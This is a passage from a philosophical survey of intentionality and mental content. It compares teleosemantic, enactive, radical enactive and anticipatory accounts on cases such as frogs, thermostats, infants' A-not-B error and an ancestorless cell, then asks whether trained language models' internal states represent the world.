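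Other critics call the hard problem a "universal acid". They argue that if it defeats the attempt to get truth from selection, it should also defeat the attempt to get truth from social practices. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences that their rivals have neglected. That is a good reason to look for an explanation in those sciences, but it isn't an explanation itself. Teleosemanticists can use the same sciences, since on their theory learning and cultural transmission also confer functions.

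In *Being clear on content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) argues that the account leaves out most of what cognitive scientists study. He accepts Ur-intentionality for certain bacteria whose internal magnets steer them away from toxic water. These bacteria evolved to respond to magnetic fields, and saying what the magnets represent would explain nothing further. But a rat's map of its surroundings, if it has one, can be accurate or inaccurate, and it doesn't depend on any social practice. The same seems true of what solitary animals perceive. Coelho Mollo therefore proposes a middle category of states that have content without being beliefs or desires.

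Hutto and Myin would deny that perception and maps have content at all. As Coelho Mollo says, they must then explain perception, memory and planning in as much detail as cognitive scientists do using representations. In 2015, he thought they had not done so.

### Two tests for content

Mann and Pain dispute the fifth premise of the argument for the hard problem of content, which combines two requirements that they distinguish. They argue that teleosemantics meets the requirement of truth and doesn't need to meet the other, that a state present its target in a particular way.

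Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemantics starts with a correlation and adds a function to it. Mann and Pain concede that this may describe Dretske's and Neander's theories, but deny that it describes Millikan's. A correlation is a statistical relation that holds across many cases. Millikan's theory instead uses a mapping relation, which is the correspondence a signal is supposed to have with the world, given what its producer and consumer evolved to do together.

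The frog's signal correlates far better with small dark things than with flies, but the mapping relation picks out flies, because flies explain why frogs have the signal. The first two premises of the hard problem may be right about covariance, but Millikan doesn't derive truth from covariance.

Mapping also distinguishes truth from normal functioning. If a nerve in the frog's eye misfires just as a fly passes, the signal is true by luck, even though the eye has malfunctioned. When a healthy frog snaps at a shadow, its eye is working normally but the signal is false. This partly answers Burge, who objected to equating inaccuracy with malfunction.

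Haugeland had a different reason for doubting that biology can supply truth. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Every normal bird of the species also avoids butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland concluded that the birds aren't mistaking the stripes for yellow, because reacting to the stripes is part of how the mechanism normally works. In his view, real representation requires a commitment to objects behaving consistently, and birds lack this commitment. Mann and Pain reply that the commitment might itself rest on functions.

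A consumer-based theory seems to have a more direct answer. The birds' reaction exists because it kept their ancestors from eating poison, so it means something like "poisonous". It is false of the striped butterflies even if the whole species shares it. The theory doesn't show that the birds mistake the stripes for *yellow*, but that question concerns how they represent the butterflies and belongs to the test of presentation.

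Mann and Pain explain that test with a man called Fred. He is only mildly interested when he reads in the morning paper that Mark Twain has died. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved local eccentric, has died, and Fred is upset. Fred doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. His two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances, so their truth conditions can't explain why only one of them upset him.

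Fred's beliefs about Twain and about his neighbour concern the same man, but on Gottlob Frege's account they differ in content, as beliefs about "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" do. Millikan instead says Fred has two separate inner structures, which she calls unicepts, for recognising and tracking the man. The name "Twain" activates one and the sight of his neighbour activates the other, so the beliefs affect Fred differently even though they have the same content. If this works, even human beliefs don't need the feature that Hutto and Myin say frogs lack.

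The case for the frog's content doesn't depend on unicepts, which would be a risky basis because Frege's solution still has many defenders. Even if Frege was right about people, it doesn't follow that a state must present its target in some special way to be true or false. The fifth premise depends on that further claim, which Hutto and Myin give little reason to accept. They have even said there is a workable idea of a kind of content that doesn't distinguish a thing from the way it is presented.

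Hutto and Myin's other argument, that content adds nothing to the explanation, is harder to dismiss. Mann and Pain say that the truth of the signal explains why the frog succeeds. Hutto and Myin say that a correspondence between the frog and its surroundings explains it, and they agree with Millikan about which correspondence that is. Mann and Pain worry that the dispute could then be merely verbal, but think that the test of presentation prevents this. If frogs don't have to pass that test, the disagreement about frogs may be mostly over whether to use the word "true".

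### What an account without content leaves out

Soutif and Márquez think the dispute is about more than a word, because teleosemiotics can't explain some things that teleosemantics explains, such as perceptual error. Suppose a dog called Fido acts as if he has chased a cat up a tree, but there is no cat. Teleosemiotics can explain why Fido's prey-catching system has failed, since it was selected for catching prey and has caught none. But the system would have failed in the same way if a cat had been sitting out of reach, even though Fido's perception would not have been wrong.

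Scientists describe real errors in such terms too. Frogs and toads sometimes flick their tongues at large, fast-moving objects up to a metre away that they could never swallow. Researchers usually say that the animal has misjudged the distance.

Hutto and Myin could reply that Fido's visual system has its own function of responding to animals that are there, and fails at it only when the tree is empty. This reply separates the two cases, but a visual response that is right if a cat is there and wrong if it isn't looks very much like a state with correctness conditions.

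Soutif and Márquez also describe a case in which there is a cat in the tree, but it is Tibby, the twin of Fido's usual quarry, Tabby. In one sense Fido is chasing Tibby, and in another he is chasing Tabby, because that is who he takes the cat to be. Teleosemiotics does not allow the second description. Its defenders can reply that the example begs the question, since they deny that dogs take cats to be anyone. The example is therefore less persuasive than the tongue-flicking, which scientists have a practical reason to describe as an error of judgement.

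Their last complaint is that teleosemiotics isn't testable. Millikan's theory implies that the frog's signal means roughly "frog food", which can be compared with the contents that successful scientific explanations assign. Those explanations mention size, darkness and movement, so Millikan's theory does badly. Teleosemiotics assigns no content, so it can't be tested this way. The complaint seems too harsh, because teleosemiotics does make claims about what frogs target, and the history of frogs could show those claims to be wrong.

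Soutif and Márquez propose instead that scientists may go on attributing content to simple animals because it is useful, whether or not the animals really have it. Biologists used the word "gene" successfully before anyone had a thorough account of what genes are. Soutif and Márquez acknowledge that their proposal is compatible with the view that basic minds have no content. The losses they describe are therefore reasons for scientists to keep talking about content, but only indirect evidence that frogs and dogs have any.

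### Whether the directedness is real

Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, think that anyone who denies that simple creatures have content should also deny that they have directedness. Like Villalobos and Ward, who use the example of a candle flame, they point out that lifeless things also respond selectively. For example, water mixes with wine but not with oil, and a metal bowl reacts with moisture and oxygen in the air, keeping its shape while it rusts.

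They argue that directedness towards a goal is an appearance that stable systems produce. A pendulum returns to its lowest point whichever way one pushes it, and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby remarked that a medieval scientist would have said it "seeks the centre". Living things are stable in a much more complicated way. A thermostat stabilises one quantity and a greenhouse three or four, while an animal stabilises many that affect one another. When one moves too far from its normal range, the animal's behaviour keeps changing until the quantity recovers. Animals are also precarious, because they cannot be switched off and on again like a thermostat.

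Abramova and Villalobos think the apparent purpose in an animal's behavior is misleading, just as the Sun's apparent motion round the Earth is. Someone who watches a dehydrated animal walk to the kitchen and drink will naturally see a purpose in what it does, and there is a good explanation for this appearance, as there is for the Sun's.

The comparison with the Sun is doubtful. Astronomers gave up the idea that the Sun circles the Earth because it conflicts with how the two bodies move, but nothing in the account of feedback conflicts with the claim that the animal is heading for water. The rusting bowl doesn't settle the matter either, because Hutto and Myin appeal to selection, and bowls weren't selected for rusting. Abramova and Villalobos could reply, following Maturana, that what a system does now depends only on its present structure. The Swampman thought experiment is used to make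 the same objection to teleosemantics, and Hutto and Myin face it too because they kept the appeal to selection history.

Kiverstein and Rietveld have almost the opposite worry. They accept directedness without content but think that a tendency to respond to a target is not enough for it, since missile guidance systems and thermostats also have that tendency. They prefer to speak of skilled intentionality, a creature's responsiveness to affordances, which are the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to a creature with the right abilities.

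A rabbit nibbling a carrot is also ready to run to a nearby hole. If something rustles in the bushes, the hole immediately matters more to it than the carrot, though the carrot keeps some of its appeal. A fixed link between one stimulus and one response can't explain this readiness for several actions at once. Such responses can also be better or worse without being true or false. A weaver bird building a nest, for instance, adjusts its work when the materials aren't holding together.

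This describes rabbits and birds better than a list of targets does, but it may not fit the simplest creatures. A tick hangs from a branch until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops. Kiverstein and Rietveld concede that ticks may have only the kind of responses that Ur-intentionality describes.

### When the target isn't there

A view on which basic directedness has no content must still explain what a creature is directed at when its target is missing. The easiest case is a target that existed in the past. In an online exchange with Hutto and Myin, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson described young songbirds that listen to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. They sing badly at first and gradually learn to match the adult's song by listening to themselves. Deafened birds never learn it. Thomson argued that the bird must have stored a representation of the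 song to compare with its own singing.

Myin replied that listening to the adult changed the bird's brain in ways that explain what it later learns to sing. He called this "specificity without specification". This history explains how the bird can be directed at that particular song without describing it. But the bird also corrects its singing to fit what it has retained. The trace in its brain therefore looks more like an instruction to sing that way than a description of the adult's song, and an instruction can have satisfaction conditions without describing anything.

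Selection history can also supply a target when no particular object is present. An animal that digs in an empty burrow is directed at prey if its ancestors' digging persisted because it caught prey. Schlicht suggests that creatures without representations may be limited to targets that exist. Selection history could explain the empty burrow within that limit, because the target is a kind of thing, and other members of the kind exist or once did. If every fly died overnight, a frog that snapped at a pellet the next morning would still be targeting flies.

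The same applies to future things. A tick on its branch may be waiting for a mammal that hasn't been born. It is waiting for mammals because waiting led earlier ticks to mammals, and nothing in the tick has to represent the one that will come. If this counts as proto-intentionality, a creature can be directed at something that doesn't yet exist without representing it.

Evolutionary history can't give a creature a target that never existed. Schlicht cites Alex Morgan and Gualtiero Piccinini's argument that a neuron for tracking centaurs could never have performed its function, so it is hard to see how it could have evolved. This supports his view that being directed at a centaur requires representational machinery, though unlike Hutto and Myin, he doesn't make that machinery depend on language.

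Kiverstein and Rietveld do appeal to language in such cases. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier posited a planet between Mercury and the Sun, and a shared practice of naming planets and predicting their movements allowed him to be wrong about it. The practice explains how people can discuss such a planet together, but it is less clear whether it explains what Le Verrier was thinking about when he worked alone, since the practice contained no planet for his thoughts to be directed at.

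Ur-intentionality seems to qualify as a simple form of intentionality, though not the form that puzzled Brentano in 1911. It differs from ordinary relations such as kicking, because an animal can dig for prey that isn't there. Some philosophers would say that a state that can't be directed at the non-existent isn't intentional at all, but if Crane is right about Brentano's first edition, the original idea of intentionality didn't single out non-existent objects.

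Hutto and Myin's claim that this directedness has no content is harder to defend. When the burrow is empty, the digging is for prey because only catching prey would make it succeed. A success condition is close to the satisfaction condition that directive content provides. They could reply that the digging has a success condition, as a heart's pumping does, but that nothing in the animal represents it. But a heart isn't directed at anything, so a success condition can't be all that makes the animal directed at prey.

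The animal is also sensitive to signs of prey, such as scent. An old scent in the empty burrow has set off a response that would have been right if prey were there. A teleosemanticist would call this misrepresentation, while Hutto and Myin would say only that the animal has responded wrongly. It is hard to think of a further fact about the animal that would show which view is right.

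## The accounts compared on the same cases

Teleosemanticists and radical enactivists disagree about the empty burrow only over whether the digging animal has content. In other cases, the accounts disagree over whether there is any directedness at all. The anticipatory column in the table uses Pezzulo's requirement of a stand-in that the animal can produce unprompted, read here as a claim about all intentionality. The teleosemantic column follows the consumer-based theory of Millikan and Papineau, the enactive column Di Paolo and Thompson, and the radical column Hutto and Myin. Many of the verdicts are inferences from what these philosophers hold in general.

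| Case | Anticipatory | Teleosemantic | Enactive | Radical enactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No intentionality | Content, but borrowed | No intentionality | No intentionality |
| Coupled lasers | No intentionality | No intentionality | No intentionality | No intentionality |
| Yeast preparing for galactose | No intentionality (content for Sims) | Content, if selection favoured preparing | Directedness only | Directedness only |
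| Frog snapping at a pellet | No intentionality | Content, which is false | Directedness only | Directedness only |
| Rat pausing at a junction | Content | Content | At least directedness | Directedness only |
| Swampman | Content | No intentionality at first | At least directedness | No intentionality at first |
| New cell with no ancestors | No intentionality | No intentionality at first | Directedness only | No intentionality at first |

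On all four accounts, the receiving laser lacks intentionality. It has no separate stand-in to act on, no history of selection for matching the transmitter, and no need to keep itself going.

In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. Manufacturers keep copying the design because earlier thermostats kept rooms warm. The strip therefore has a function by the definition Millikan applies to screwdrivers, and its bending can mean that the room is too cold. A teleosemanticist can add that this content derives from the purposes of makers and users, since those purposes explain the copying.

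Enactivists deny that the thermostat is directed at anything, because it doesn't maintain itself. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, explain the difference by contrasting autopoiesis with Ashby's theory of machines. Ashby described systems whose fixed parts change state, as a switch goes from off to on. A cell's parts are transient, and its own reactions replace them. A thermostat can't make a new strip if the old one snaps.

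Suppose chemists assemble a cell that has a membrane and a metabolism and swims towards sugar when its reserves are falling. It meets Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity from the start, so an enactivist would count it as directed at its surroundings, but for anyone who bases function on selection, its swimming has no function yet.

The thermostat and the cell make a cleaner test than Swampman, because it is hard to think about Swampman without imagining a conversation with him. The thermostat has a history of copying and the cell doesn't, but only the cell maintains itself. The cell is also less far-fetched than Swampman, since the first living things on Earth had no living ancestors, though selection may already have acted on simpler chemical systems.

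Ordinary mutations raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since a useful new trait has no selected function yet. To avoid this problem, Dong and Piccinini propose in *Rethinking Biological Functions* that functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents, such as a headache that saves someone's life by sending them to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. But for the new cell to have functions on this account, "regular" must mean that a trait *would* help regularly, even if it has no track record of doing so.

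### Past selection or present organisation

The accounts differ on four main points:

| Account | Source of the norm | Whose norm | Error | The future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Present use of predictions | The individual's | A prediction that fails | The creature must represent it |
| Teleosemantic | Past selection or learning | The lineage's or the learner's | A false state | Content may concern it |
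| Enactive | Present self-maintenance | The individual's | A response that fails to protect viability | The creature must respond to trends |
| Radical enactive | Past selection or learning | The lineage's or the learner's | A failed response, but no falsehood | A target may lie in it |

One way to combine the teleosemantic and enactive accounts is to keep functions but base them on a system's present organisation. A part's function is what it contributes to the whole that sustains it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* contrasts this approach with enactivism, which uses the purposes of living things to explain other facts about them. The organisational approach tries to explain how a network of ordinary causes can have purposes.

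Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, start from processes that depend on one another. The heart pumps the blood that supplies the cells, and the cells power the heart as well as the breathing and eating that keep them supplied. As in Bickhard's own theory, a process serves a function if it helps keep such a system going.

This lets them say how bad a failure is. Heart failure stops everything else, whereas a shortsighted monkey may find less fruit but can rely more on its hearing. If the only test is whether a part does what selection favoured it for, both are simply failures. Their approach also easily handles parts that do several jobs. Calf muscles help to circulate the blood during walking, which is why passengers who sit still on long flights can develop clots. The muscles clearly contribute to circulation, though it is hard to say whether selection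 favoured them for it.

Christensen and Bickhard also argue that selection can't be the original source of norms, because a mutation must be useful before selection can favour it, and usefulness is already a norm. A teleosemanticist can reply that the mutation only has to leave its bearers with more descendants, which is a matter of cause and effect. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain why the resulting standard should matter to an animal alive now.

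They don't reject history altogether. They distinguish a process that *serves* a function from a part that *has* one, and think selection may help to explain the second. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, go further and define the functions of parts without it. A part has a function if and only if three conditions hold:

1. It contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
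2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system produces several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen fails the second, so it has no function in an animal, even though it is useful to it. A candle flame fails the third because it has no separate structures with different jobs. A defective part meets the last two but fails the first. Some defects are fatal, while others force the system to reorganise, as when a person loses their sight and finds new ways of getting around.

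On this definition, the new cell's parts have functions immediately. The thermostat's strip has no function within the thermostat, because the thermostat does nothing to produce or maintain the strip. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) consider it highly unlikely that anything outside biology has the required organisation.

The definition also changes what we should say about traits that have stopped being useful. Mossio and colleagues say that such a trait had a function but no longer has one. If content follows present function, the gut bacteria's response to lactose stopped being about maltose once the maltose stopped coming, so it couldn't be a mistake about maltose. This seems a real problem for this view, since the response still looks like a mistake.

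Reproduction is a harder problem. An animal's ovaries do little to keep it alive, and Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function relative to the individual. They suggest that these traits have functions in a larger system made up of organisms that reproduce one another. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) develop this idea in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*.

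Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, reply that the organizational account then becomes another historical theory. Mossio and Saborido, in *Functions, organization and etiology*, answer that the larger system is a network of mutual dependence, not a lineage. But a parent's ovaries contributed to the offspring before the offspring existed, so it is hard to describe this dependence without mentioning the past.

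The dispute affects whose norm a behaviour is judged by. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Selection favoured stinging because it protects the colony, so the bee has succeeded by that standard but failed by the standard of its own survival. An enactivist can say that the norm belongs to the colony, but enactivists hoped to explain how a norm could be the bee's own.

### Habits, goals and the A-not-B error

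Survival is also too coarse a standard for identifying small mistakes. When a well-fed frog snaps at a pellet, the wasted effort hardly brings it closer to death. A teleosemanticist can say exactly what went wrong, but an enactivist who appeals only to viability may have to say that nothing went wrong. McGann complains in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose* that enactivists lack an account of goals that covers people's social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance.

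Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to provide one, starting with habits. A habit is a pattern of sensing and moving that grows stronger with repetition, and so becomes more likely to recur. A single habit maintains only itself, and they compare it to a parasite. But an animal has many habits that depend on one another. Getting a drink from the fridge involves walking, bending and gripping, and each works only if the others do. This web of habits can continue only under certain conditions, which supply standards by which an act can go wrong without endangering the animal's life.

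On this view, goals are constraints on behaviour. They guide an animal as the shape of a surface guides a rolling ball, except that the animal's actions also reshape the surface. Barandiaran and Rama point out that a goal can't just be whatever state a system ends up in. If it were, nothing would count as failure, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. A goal must also stop guiding the animal's behaviour once the animal has achieved it.

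Goals serve other goals. Someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass needs to find both, and can look for the drink in the fridge, a shop or a café. If every source fails, they can give up on ginger ale and find another way to enjoy the party. Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for behaviour directed at a goal:

1. **Initiation.** The behaviour takes shape in relation to the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note wasn't walking in order to find it, but they do bend down in order to pick it up.
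2. **Adjustment.** The agent can compensate for disturbances and find a way round obstacles while keeping the same goal.
3. **Meaningful termination.** Success leads on to something else. After failure, the agent tries again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or gives up and turns to another goal that makes sense given its other ones.

A thermostat adjusts to disturbances, but if the boiler breaks, it keeps signalling for heat indefinitely. Barandiaran and Rama regard this blind repetition as a sign that behaviour isn't directed at a goal, and say that an artefact's goals come from its designers or users. A rat that finds no food behind one door and tries another does much better on this test. The frog may fail it, if Buckner is right that it would keep snapping at metal pellets no matter how many it caught.

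Their main example is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants aged 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. The error is more likely the more often the toy has been hidden at A, and it usually disappears at about 12 months.

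Piaget attributed the error to how infants represent objects. Barandiaran and Rama follow Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who attribute it to two competing tendencies. Repeated reaching has left a motor memory that draws the infant to A, while a short-term memory of the latest hiding draws it to B. Their account explains why infants do much better if they can stand up for the B trials, and why they don't reliably make the error when experimenters test where they look rather than where they reach. If infants made the error because they believed the toy was at A, their posture shouldn't matter so much.

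Barandiaran and Rama treat the error as a failure of coordination, in which the infant may look towards B while moving towards A. The behaviour is still directed at a goal. Infants crawling towards box A change course if experimenters move it, and after searching in the wrong place they look at other people more, which suggests that the result surprised them.

Termination has the least evidence, though Barandiaran and Rama consider it perhaps the most critical requirement. They found little published on what infants do immediately after failing, and rely on psychologists' personal reports that some go straight on to B. Infants also commonly repeat the error over five to seven trials, which looks more like carrying out a habit than searching for a toy.

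Failed coordination also doesn't show which of the two movements is mistaken. Reaching for A succeeds by the habit's own standard. It is a mistake only because the infant wants the toy, and that goal has a satisfaction condition. Barandiaran and Rama say that an action must involve its possible later stages from the start, but they allow that dispositions, representations of the future or something else might account for this. So they explain how a goal could belong to an individual now, but leave open whether having one requires content or a stand-in for the future.

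Their account also barely applies to the simplest organisms. A yeast cell has biological norms, but it has no web of sensorimotor habits, so it has no goals in this sense. The account still depends partly on history, too. One of its examples is a bird that flies towards a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. The bird's present tendencies explain where it is going, but why it heads for that place rather than another depends on what happened there before.

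### Selection without offspring

Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, argue instead that persisting can itself be a form of selection. They start from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which applies to systems that keep a boundary and stay within a limited range of states. A bacterium does this, whereas a drop of ink in water soon spreads out. Free energy is a statistical measure of how unlikely a system's sensory states are, given its past. Friston argues that persisting systems will appear to keep it low by acting on their surroundings and by changing internally.

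Mann and Pain connect this to Millikan's definition of function in four steps:

1. The system keeps returning to states it has been in before.
2. An earlier stage counts as an "ancestor" of a later stage in the same state, because the later one is as it is partly because the earlier one was.
3. The earlier stages affected the surroundings in ways that helped to keep the system within its range.
4. Those effects help to explain why the present stage exists, so producing them is its function.

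They then find a producer, a signal and a consumer inside the boundary. The sensory part produces an internal state, and the part that acts responds to it. If the internal state makes the system move south, and moving south succeeds when there is danger to the north, the state means there is danger to the north.

Friston says that internal states implicitly model the surroundings, but this could be a very weak claim. In Mann and Pain's example, the locations of drivers wearing coats would implicitly model the locations of car crashes, because rain makes both more likely. Functions give us a reason to care about some correlations more than others.

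If the argument works, the new cell and Swampman don't need descendants to acquire functions. Mann and Pain hold that Swampman begins with no functions and no defined free energy, because both depend on a track record. They think he gains functions gradually as he survives, much as Shea's theory allows.

This requires a very broad notion of ancestry. Mann and Pain accept a reviewer's complaint that they stretch Millikan's notion of function almost as far as it will go. They also set aside the question of which real systems meet Friston's conditions. A thermostat seems to meet them, because its reading and its switch keep returning to the same states, and its own switching helps to explain why. It would then have a function independently of its makers. A good reply is that the switching keeps the temperature steady but does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. However, this reply relies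 on self-maintenance, which is the enactivists' criterion.

Beni and Friston (2024) propose distinguishing kinds of goal-directedness by the "temporal thickness" of a system's model, roughly how far the model extends in time. This might separate the rat from the thermostat, but it could also rank simple organisms too high, as Sims's measure of reach did.

### Facts and words

Some of the disagreements are about facts, such as whether selection maintains the yeast's early response because of what comes next, or whether hippocampal sequences guide a rat's choices. Watching infants for longer after a failed search would test Barandiaran and Rama's account of them.

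The dispute over whether the frog's signal is false or its response has merely failed looks mostly verbal, as does part of the dispute between teleosemantics and the anticipatory account. Anyone can reserve "intentional" for creatures that produce stand-ins unprompted, as long as they don't infer from this that the frog's signal has no correctness conditions. Barandiaran and Rama use the word even more narrowly, for agents that can reshape their own goals, so when they say infants don't qualify, they aren't denying that infants are directed at toys.

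The ancestorless cell is different in that everyone can agree on all the facts about it. Separate words for present and historical function would help, since the cell's swimming has only a present function. But this doesn't settle what its states are about, because the two kinds of function can assign different contents to the same state, as they did for the gut bacteria in the flask without maltose. History explains why the bacteria responded as they did, and present organisation explains whether responding was good for them. Someone who wants content to explain both will have to say what a state's content is when the two kinds of function assign different ones.

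## What trained networks represent, and whether they look ahead

Unlike the newly assembled cell, a trained neural network has a long history of correction and does nothing to keep itself in existence. An enactivist will conclude that it isn't directed at anything. The question is less settled for teleosemanticists, because on many versions of their theory learning can confer functions. The anticipatory account requires a stand-in for the future, and whether the network has one depends on how it works now.

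Even if a network's states have content, they may not represent anything that is not yet present. As the frog example showed, a theory can attribute content to a signal without treating that content as being about the future.

### How training can play the part of selection

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the first stage in making a large language model, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

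Suppose that in some set of weather reports the next word is equally likely to be "rain" or "sun". A network that can't tell the reports apart gives each word a probability of 0.5. The usual measure of error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next, so its error is 1 bit per prediction. Now suppose that some weights produce an internal state that occurs in reports of wet weather, and that "rain" follows the state nine times out of ten. "Sun" follows just as reliably when the state is missing. If the network uses the state to give the likelier word a probability of 0.9, its average error falls to

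−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Training strengthens these weights because the state they produce lowers the error. This resembles the teleosemantic account of the frog. Earlier layers produce the state, later layers use it, and the arrangement persists because of its past effects. Training involves no population of competing networks, so it is closer to learning than to natural selection, but Shea's theory allows for learning too.

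The example also raises the problem of the fly and the small dark thing again. The state helped because it correlated both with wet weather and with certain words on the page, but only the words affected the error directly.

### The case for content about the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that a network trained only on text could represent anything but text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) describes their thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never dealt with a coconut and can't connect the signals to one.

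In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models, unlike the octopus, can have internal states that are about things in the world. The final version, published in 2026, sets two conditions for such a state. The state must carry information about the thing through suitable causal links, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

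They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. People who perceive and act in the world write the models' training text, so the text carries information about its subject matter. Most people who think about enriched uranium are also connected to it only through what others have said.

Training a network on sensory data would not obviously give it states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would learn from much richer data than text, but it would still have only records of other creatures' interactions with the world. They conclude that neither having a body nor being trained on images is necessary or sufficient for having states about the world.

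For the second condition, their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The network produces several answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People rank the answers by standards such as helpfulness and factual accuracy.
3. A second network learns to predict these rankings.
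4. Training then adjusts the first network so that its answers score well with the second.

If accurate answers score well in training, states that help the network give them will tend to survive. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that such states have the function of tracking facts, and that the network misrepresents when one of them leads it to a false answer. They don't require the network to be reliable, because a state's function depends on the successes that explain why the state is there, as it does for the frog that usually misses.

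Their argument about pre-training is more tentative. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. They expect this to produce content about the world only in limited domains, where the text closely follows the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, likewise reject the argument that a system trained to predict words can't also represent the world.

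### Words, beliefs or facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the teleosemantic approach but draws a different conclusion from it. It argues that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects their states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in judgements of the model's answers.

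The difference shows when the people ranking the answers are wrong. Suppose they have false beliefs about five of 100 questions and true beliefs about the rest. A network that always gave the true answer would satisfy them 95 times, while one that always gave the answer they believed would satisfy them 100 times, so training would favour the second.

This is a serious problem for the argument from fine-tuning, because the comparison with the frog counts against it. On a consumer-based theory, the frog's signal means "fly" because flies feed the frog and specks of dirt don't. But a false answer that the raters believe earns the same reward as a true one. The reward depends on what the raters believe, so by the same reasoning the state is about what they believe.

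The objection is weaker where training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers also train models on programming problems, where a program can reward the model if its code passes a set of tests. Whether the code passes doesn't depend on what people believe about it. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems for controlling robots, trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement. At least some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result. These cases fit the teleosemantic account better than a chatbot trained on people's rankings does.

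Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory gained credibility from animals like the frog, which have to deal with the same world that selects them. Training selects a language model for producing suitable language, and any connection its history has to the world comes from the people who wrote the text and judged the answers.

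Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. Their use of words soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they would die without a suit. The model may keep recommending a step outside for fresh air until it learns from text the settlers have written.

The example shows that the model's knowledge is out of date, but a history of selection often leaves knowledge out of date. Frogs moved to a pond with many drifting seeds and no flies would go on snapping. Teleosemanticists would say that the frogs' signals still meant "fly" and were now usually false. They can say the same of the model's states on Mars.

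Cojocariu also points out that the frog's signal stops when the fly leaves, whereas a language model's states can reflect how people write about fire with no fire present. But if content required its object to be present, nobody could think about dinosaurs. The stronger part of the objection is that the model's standard of success comes from people. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that dependence on people explains how a model's states came to have content and doesn't show that they lack it. This is a good answer to the charge that the causal chain is too long, but it doesn't settle which content the chain supplies when raters make mistakes.

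### Functions that come from deployment

Both sides of that dispute assume that a network's training determines its functions. Iwan Williams rejects this assumption in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk in the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference (ESPP 2026). Williams proposes that an AI system's functions are whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. On this view, if a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of its functions, even if it was trained only to predict text.

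It is less obvious how the network's *parts* could get functions this way, since engineers usually don't know what the parts do. Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals help it survive by forming the plates, so Williams holds that forming them is the minerals' function. Similarly, if a state inside a chatbot helps it answer questions by carrying information about rainfall, carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

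Williams's main argument is that this proposal suits what researchers want to explain. They usually examine a model's internal states to learn why it succeeds or fails at its present job, which may differ from what training rewarded. The proposal also means that if people use a chatbot to find out the truth, an answer that repeats a popular error is a failure, even if mistaken raters would have rewarded it in training.

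The drawback is that the standard then depends on the users. A company that deployed the same network to write fiction would give its states different functions without changing anything inside it. This makes the network more like the thermostat, whose content is derived. Which information each internal state carries still doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but the network's deployment doesn't show whether it has original intentionality.

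### Information that a network uses

All these theories require more than a correlation inside the network. Researchers often look for correlations by training a probe, a simple program that reads some fact off the network's activity. Williams (2025) describes studies in which the similarities between a model's responses to colour words partly matched those between the colours, and probes recovered the dates of events and the locations of landmarks.

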